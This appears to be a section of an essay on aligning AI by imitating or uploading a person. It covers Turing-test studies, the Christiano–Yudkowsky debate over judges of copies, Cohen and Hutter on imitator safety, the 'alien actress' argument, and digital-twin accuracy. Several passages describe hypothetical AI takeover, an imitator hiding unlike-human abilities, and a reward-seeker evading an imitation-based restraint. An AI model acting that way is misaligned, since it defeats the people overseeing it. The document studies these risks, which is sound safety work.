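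People are poor judges of whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with one of each at the same time for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. In a Finnish test described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected judges to beat chance, but 47% of the judges' final verdicts were right and 44% were wrong.

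By Christiano's standard, 73% is a failure. A perfect copy would score 50%, and anyone who reversed the participants' verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes this point about a similar result, where the judge separated people from machines quite well but attached the wrong labels. It also notes that naive judges, including humans, have difficulty taking diversity into account. Each answer can look fine even if the copy gives much the same answer every time.

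Judges do better when they know the person. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, often preferred the imitations to the volunteer's real replies. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. Trained classifiers also do well. Those that Pagan and colleagues used relied partly on emotional tone, and still spotted 70–80% of machine-written replies after the researchers had tuned the imitations. Both studies mostly used small models that are now well behind the best, so newer imitations may be harder to catch. Still, a friend or a good classifier would plausibly notice things that a stranger misses in five minutes.

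*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that a large enough language model can fool a judge of limited size after being trained only to predict the next token, or piece of text. A judge's *advantage* is the gap between how often it flags the model's text and how often it flags real text. Minimising the prediction error yields a model against which no judge up to a chosen size, reading $k$ tokens at a time, has an advantage above $\epsilon$, even though training doesn't involve the judge. But the model size that the proof allows grows with the size of the judge and with $1/\epsilon^4$, so tightening $\epsilon$ from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies it by $10^{16}$. A smaller model might do as well, since this is only an upper bound, but we can't rely on the theorem to rule out one-in-a-million disasters. The theorem also gives the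 imitator more capacity than the judge, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about the case where the two are equal.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), arguing that a copy that passes a human judge could still have any bad property that humans can't detect. He added that a machine judge would have to be at least as smart as the modeller, and its users would have to trust it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and hoped to rely on other safeguards, including an overseer with some insight into how the weaker system thinks.

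The users need to be able to trust the judge, because a judge that isn't trying will fail to tell the copy from the person, just as a capable judge would if the copy were perfect. They could test the judge by giving it a copy they know is faulty, such as one with the serotonin skew, and seeing whether it objects. This would be routine quality control for text generators, but for uploads it would mean deliberately creating a psychopath.

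### The people inside the test

Yudkowsky wanted to test small pieces of brain so that the AGI could avoid mindcrime. Christiano's test lacks that protection, because an upload has to run before it can answer anything. Asking only yes-or-no questions doesn't help, since the simulated person still has to think about the question.

An upload that gives one answer per waking minute lives through about ten days to produce 10,000 answers. If the modeller revises the copy a thousand times and tests each version, the total is about 28 years of waking experience, divided among a thousand people who each exist for ten days. Targeted testing makes those days worse, because the situations most likely to expose a missing conscience include temptation, threats and grief. The judge may add to the harm if the best way to predict the researcher's answers is to run a detailed model of her.

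## The imitation view: train a copy on what the person does

Imitation learning makes a copy of a person from her answers, without scanning her brain, whereas Christiano's judge uses a copy's answers to grade it once it is finished. A model learns from records of her behaviour to assign a probability to each thing she might do next. If the model gave probability $q$ to what she actually did, its penalty is $-\log q$. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave her actual reply a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave that reply a 1% chance. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

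The model might write her emails very well without containing anything that resembles her brain. Whether that matters depends on what it does in situations the records don't cover.

### Would a good imitator be dangerous?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who had it would let everyone die. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, while training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. They therefore ask for a high degree of rigour from anyone who predicts disaster. They do see an extinction risk in AI systems that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible.

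The argument sets such a low standard for an upload that a copy without a conscience could meet it, since some people have none. The upload plan would also put the copy in a position no human has been in, with a large say in what AI gets built. Perhaps nobody has taken over the world only because nobody has been able to. If so, the argument depends on what this particular person would be willing to do, and therefore on how accurately the model has captured her.

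Most of the paper deals with stories in which some part of the imitator pursues ends of its own. One comes from a January 2023 tweet by Yudkowsky, who pointed out that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal) must contain the ability to do it. In the version that Cohen and Hutter attack, the part that does this reasoning discovers that controlling humans would serve its ends best, so it takes control.

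Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people only takes planning like theirs, which is decent but a bit lazy. Working out a plan is also different from carrying it out. Suppose the imitator has to predict someone who is trying to manufacture computers. Its planning part takes in the goal and the available keystrokes, and works out which emails and payments would achieve the goal. No computers get made, because nothing in the imitator sends the emails. The plan could take effect by itself only if the planning part were solving a different problem, in which the available actions were writing values into the machine's own memory, and predicting a human doesn't require solving that problem.

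This seems right for a model that only makes predictions. But the users of an upload want to act on its output. If it writes an email, they may well send it, and their protection then is that the email is one she would have written.

### Upload sufficiency and upload necessity

Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), favours imitation too, but suspects that large neural networks trained to imitate are unsafe by default. His reason for pursuing it anyway is that a fast copy of one's own brain may be the only possible example of a smarter agent that is aligned with a less intelligent one. He splits this idea into four claims:

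- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of serving only the original's wishes.
- Weak upload necessity: in practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of that person is at its core.
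- Strong upload necessity: a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation is impossible.

Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency, thinks strong sufficiency roughly holds for some people, and finds strong necessity plausible. His title comes from the necessity claims, according to which an AI that learns what someone wants by watching them would need a more and more detailed model of them, until the model was an emulation. If he is right, any alignment method that works will have to solve something like faithful simulation.

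The support for these claims is mostly introspective. Wyeth wouldn't exploit his own emulation and doesn't think it would scheme against him, but he knows of no airtight mathematical argument either way. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, questioned the necessity claim. He suggested that there may be facts about how to turn vague human feelings into definite preferences. An AI could use those facts without emulating the person, while an emulation might never work them out. Wyeth answered that his plan doesn't depend on this, because uploads would have plenty of time to settle it later. That's fair, since the plan requires only the sufficiency claim.

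Even an accurate copy of a person may not stay aligned. Wyeth accepts that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane could break its alignment. Arbital's plan uses that same speed, although its fifty uploads would have each other for company. Wyeth also expects an emulation to drift away from the person it copies unless it keeps studying her.

### The alien actress

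Yudkowsky's main objection to imitation is that predicting a person is harder than being one. He made this argument about language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Someone making up a string of nonsense words can effortlessly end it with "mongo", but a mind that hears the earlier words and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next must know an extraordinary amount about the speaker. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the rest.

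Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who guesses which mistakes you will make and then acts them out. Even if every guess is right, the actress needn't be as error-prone as you are. People discussing imitation learning now use the term "alien actress" for a mind that is quite unlike a human's but very good at playing a human. A copy of the researcher might then have abilities the researcher lacks, and nobody would know how the copy would behave if it stopped playing her.

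Readers pointed out that most tasks leave room for more-than-human skill, so having that room doesn't by itself show that a model will acquire the skill. Christiano agreed that such models are predictors, that they probably think in ways very unlike humans, and that they would become much smarter than humans in the limit. He thought it was a separate question whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict a person or does it by predicting one, for instance by following her reasoning step by step. He expected AI to transform the world well before it reached the limit, which would leave that question to be answered by experiment.

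A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* argues that nobody needs to care whether the actress is "really drunk" as long as she stays in character. Perhaps it likewise doesn't matter what produces an imitation of a person. But an upload would have to stay in character for decades, in situations for which there is no script.

Cohen and Hutter give a better reason for calm in discussing an older argument by Yudkowsky about the part of a predictor that decides where to direct attention. This part exists to improve one prediction, and its choices have never visibly affected anything outside that computation. The simplest model of its situation therefore includes no effect on the wider world, and nothing would lead it to look for one. This makes it less likely that the predictor has long-term goals of its own while it imitates the person. A predictor without such goals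 could still imitate the person wrongly in a new situation.

### Making prediction easier

Wyeth accepts the actress argument and tries to remove the cause of the problem it describes. Suppose the researcher might answer a question in any of 1,000 equally likely ways. A single run of a perfect simulation of her has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching her real answer, so the trainers learn almost nothing from a mismatch. They have to ask for probabilities instead. To estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance to within about 10%, the learner would have to run the simulation around 100,000 times. Training will favour something that finds the probabilities with less computation, and that could be an actress.

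If the researcher's next action were certain, a single run would be enough, and simulating her would be no harder than predicting her. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the learner rich recordings of her brain activity and other bodily measurements. These narrow down what she is about to do, though they fall short of the complete scan that uploading needs. With a fresh recording, however, the learner could read off a decision she had already made. So the trainers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, leaving the learner more of the thinking to reproduce.

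Wyeth would also train the agent from scratch, because one built on a huge existing language model might start out much smarter than the person. If the other precautions failed, an agent trained from scratch would probably have roughly human ability.

If the brain is chaotic, an old recording doesn't determine what she will do, so in this scheme simulating her and predicting her become different tasks again just when the learner has to do the most thinking. Wyeth hopes that a learner that begins by simulating her will keep doing so as the problem gets harder. That could happen, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

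Wyeth himself regards the person's surroundings as the biggest obstacle. If she reacts to a phone call that the learner couldn't hear, the learner has to predict phone calls as well as her behavior, and a model that is good at predicting the outside world is more than a copy of one person. To avoid this, the trainers would have to record her in a carefully constructed environment, which presumably wouldn't be much like the rest of her life.

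### Questions the person never heard

A copy that matches the person on each question may still go wrong over a long series. In 2015 Christiano defended the idea that an AI designed to consult its users could instead predict what they would say. Yudkowsky (2015) answered that this works only if people's behaviour doesn't depend on having experienced the earlier questions. By the hundredth question, a real user would remember the previous 99, but if the AI only simulates the questions, the real person has experienced none of them.

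Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a user would make at least once in 100 rounds, and that would be catastrophic to leave out of all 100. It could be "stop, this has gone far enough". In any single round, she probably won't say it. If the chance is 1% per round and the rounds are independent, she has about a 63% chance of saying it at least once. But a copy that always gives the most likely response will never say it.

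Sampling answers in proportion to their probability solves this simple case. But she might say "stop" because her unease had been building for 99 rounds. Her chance of saying it would then rise as she went on, and the copy would need to remember the earlier simulated rounds and let them affect its answers as they would have affected hers. It wouldn't learn this from records of her answering isolated questions.

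Yudkowsky expected Christiano to say that leaving out the remark on the hundredth round is just a bad prediction. He agreed, but thought it was the kind of mistake an AI with a partial model of her would make. There might also be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds. He allowed that an AI might get complete coverage from a molecular-level examination of someone's brain "plus some amount of mindcrime", but imitation was supposed to make such a scan unnecessary.

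### Learning over weeks and months

An upload that works for decades also has to learn, and by the end it should know things that nobody knew when the trainers made their records. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has made this point against Wyeth's proposals. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) describes real learning as a process that permanently changes the learner's adjustable parameters, or weights, making it more competent the longer it runs. A typical imitator's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce years of change in her brain using only its temporary activity.

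Byrnes proposed a test to Wyeth based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A researcher would train AlphaZero to a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and record every stage of its improvement. The researcher would then train an ordinary neural network to imitate that record, freeze its weights, and have it continue the improvement to 3,500, far beyond any human. Byrnes is sure this would fail. Wyeth thinks a future imitator could do it if it could also play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

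A related dispute under Byrnes's post is about whether a language model trained on text without any linear algebra could go beyond a linear algebra textbook placed in front of it. Byrnes predicts it couldn't, because it would see each page "with fresh eyes" every time it produced a word. One reader replied that a model can write explanations for its own later use and learn to write ones it will grasp quickly. Success by today's leading models wouldn't settle the dispute, because their makers also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than resemblance to a person.

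Wyeth's broader answer is that a good enough imitation of a person must learn, because people do. His imitator can change its weights while it runs, and it learns how to change them from the researcher's records. Byrnes thinks this is possible in principle if the trainers start with a family of learning methods that includes the human one. This seems the right target, but someone would have to write down such a family, and doing so is a good part of understanding how brains learn.

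Byrnes then asked why Wyeth would need anything more, since a million such copies could run at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth said that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what a correct imitation would be, since no human has lived that long. At the speed in Arbital's plan, each upload would live through 1,000 years in 37 days.

### Will her values carry over?

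A copy might learn well and still apply her values badly in circumstances she never faced. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Wyeth's post, noting that machine learning is notoriously unreliable when conditions differ from those in training. Wyeth replied that generalization is improving quickly in practice and that the theory is catching up. If the problem remains, he thinks trainers can arrange for a copy that stops sharing her values to stop being competent too, so that they could try again.

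It would help a great deal if a model that learned a person's abilities also learned her conscience, but it isn't clear what would tie the two together. Yudkowsky's serotonin example is frightening because the upload stays clever but loses its conscience. A thousand records of a researcher solving problems would teach the model a lot about her ability but little about how she would treat people who were completely in her power.

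Cohen and Hutter have become less optimistic on this point. With Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they studied a common way of restraining AI in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Developers train a system to earn rewards, but penalise it for straying too far from what an imitator of some trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that she would never take. The reward-seeking system can choose one of those and incur only a modest penalty. A pure imitator doesn't seek rewards, so the result doesn't refute the earlier paper, but it does show that a system can stay close to an imitator and still do things the person never would.

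### Language models that answer as particular people

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI can stand in for specific people. Most of these "digital twins" are general language models that are given a description of someone and answer on their behalf. Wyeth warned against this method, which he thought was even less likely to produce a copy that generalizes properly than further training of an existing model. The studies therefore mostly test a simpler version of the imitation view, in which the model is given a description of the person instead of being trained on what they do.

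The best-known example is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, as each person would. The model matched about 69% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched about 81% of their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. The study's headline figure of 85% is the first number divided by the second. The results were stronger for groups. Across five published experiments, the simulated participants reproduced the same four findings as the real participants.

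Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, from more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. The last session repeated some earlier questions to measure how consistently people answered. AI "twins" of the participants predicted their answers to these questions with about 72% accuracy, while the participants' own answers were about 82% consistent between sessions.

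These figures, which sound close to human consistency, are easy to overrate. If 90 out of 100 people say they would return a lost wallet, a model that answers "yes" for everybody scores 90% and gets the group nearly right without using any information about individuals. In a later set of 19 studies by Toubia's group, twins were 75% accurate, but so were models given only demographics, such as age and sex. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's, which measures how well a twin tracks the differences *between* people, was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Detailed personal information did raise this correlation, so the twins captured a little about individuals.

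Comparing a twin with the person's own retest is a sensible way to allow for ordinary inconsistency, but equal scores can come from different kinds of error. A person may waver between "agree" and "strongly agree" on all sorts of questions, while her twin is consistently wrong about honesty and right about everything else. Even with the same average score, the twin would be much less trustworthy.

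Surveys also record what people say about themselves when little is at stake. Somebody without a conscience can give the same answers as everyone else. Researchers could build twins of people who are about to take a job with real power over others and, after a year, compare the twins' decisions with the ones those people made. But they would have no retest to compare with, because a person can take a job for the first time only once.
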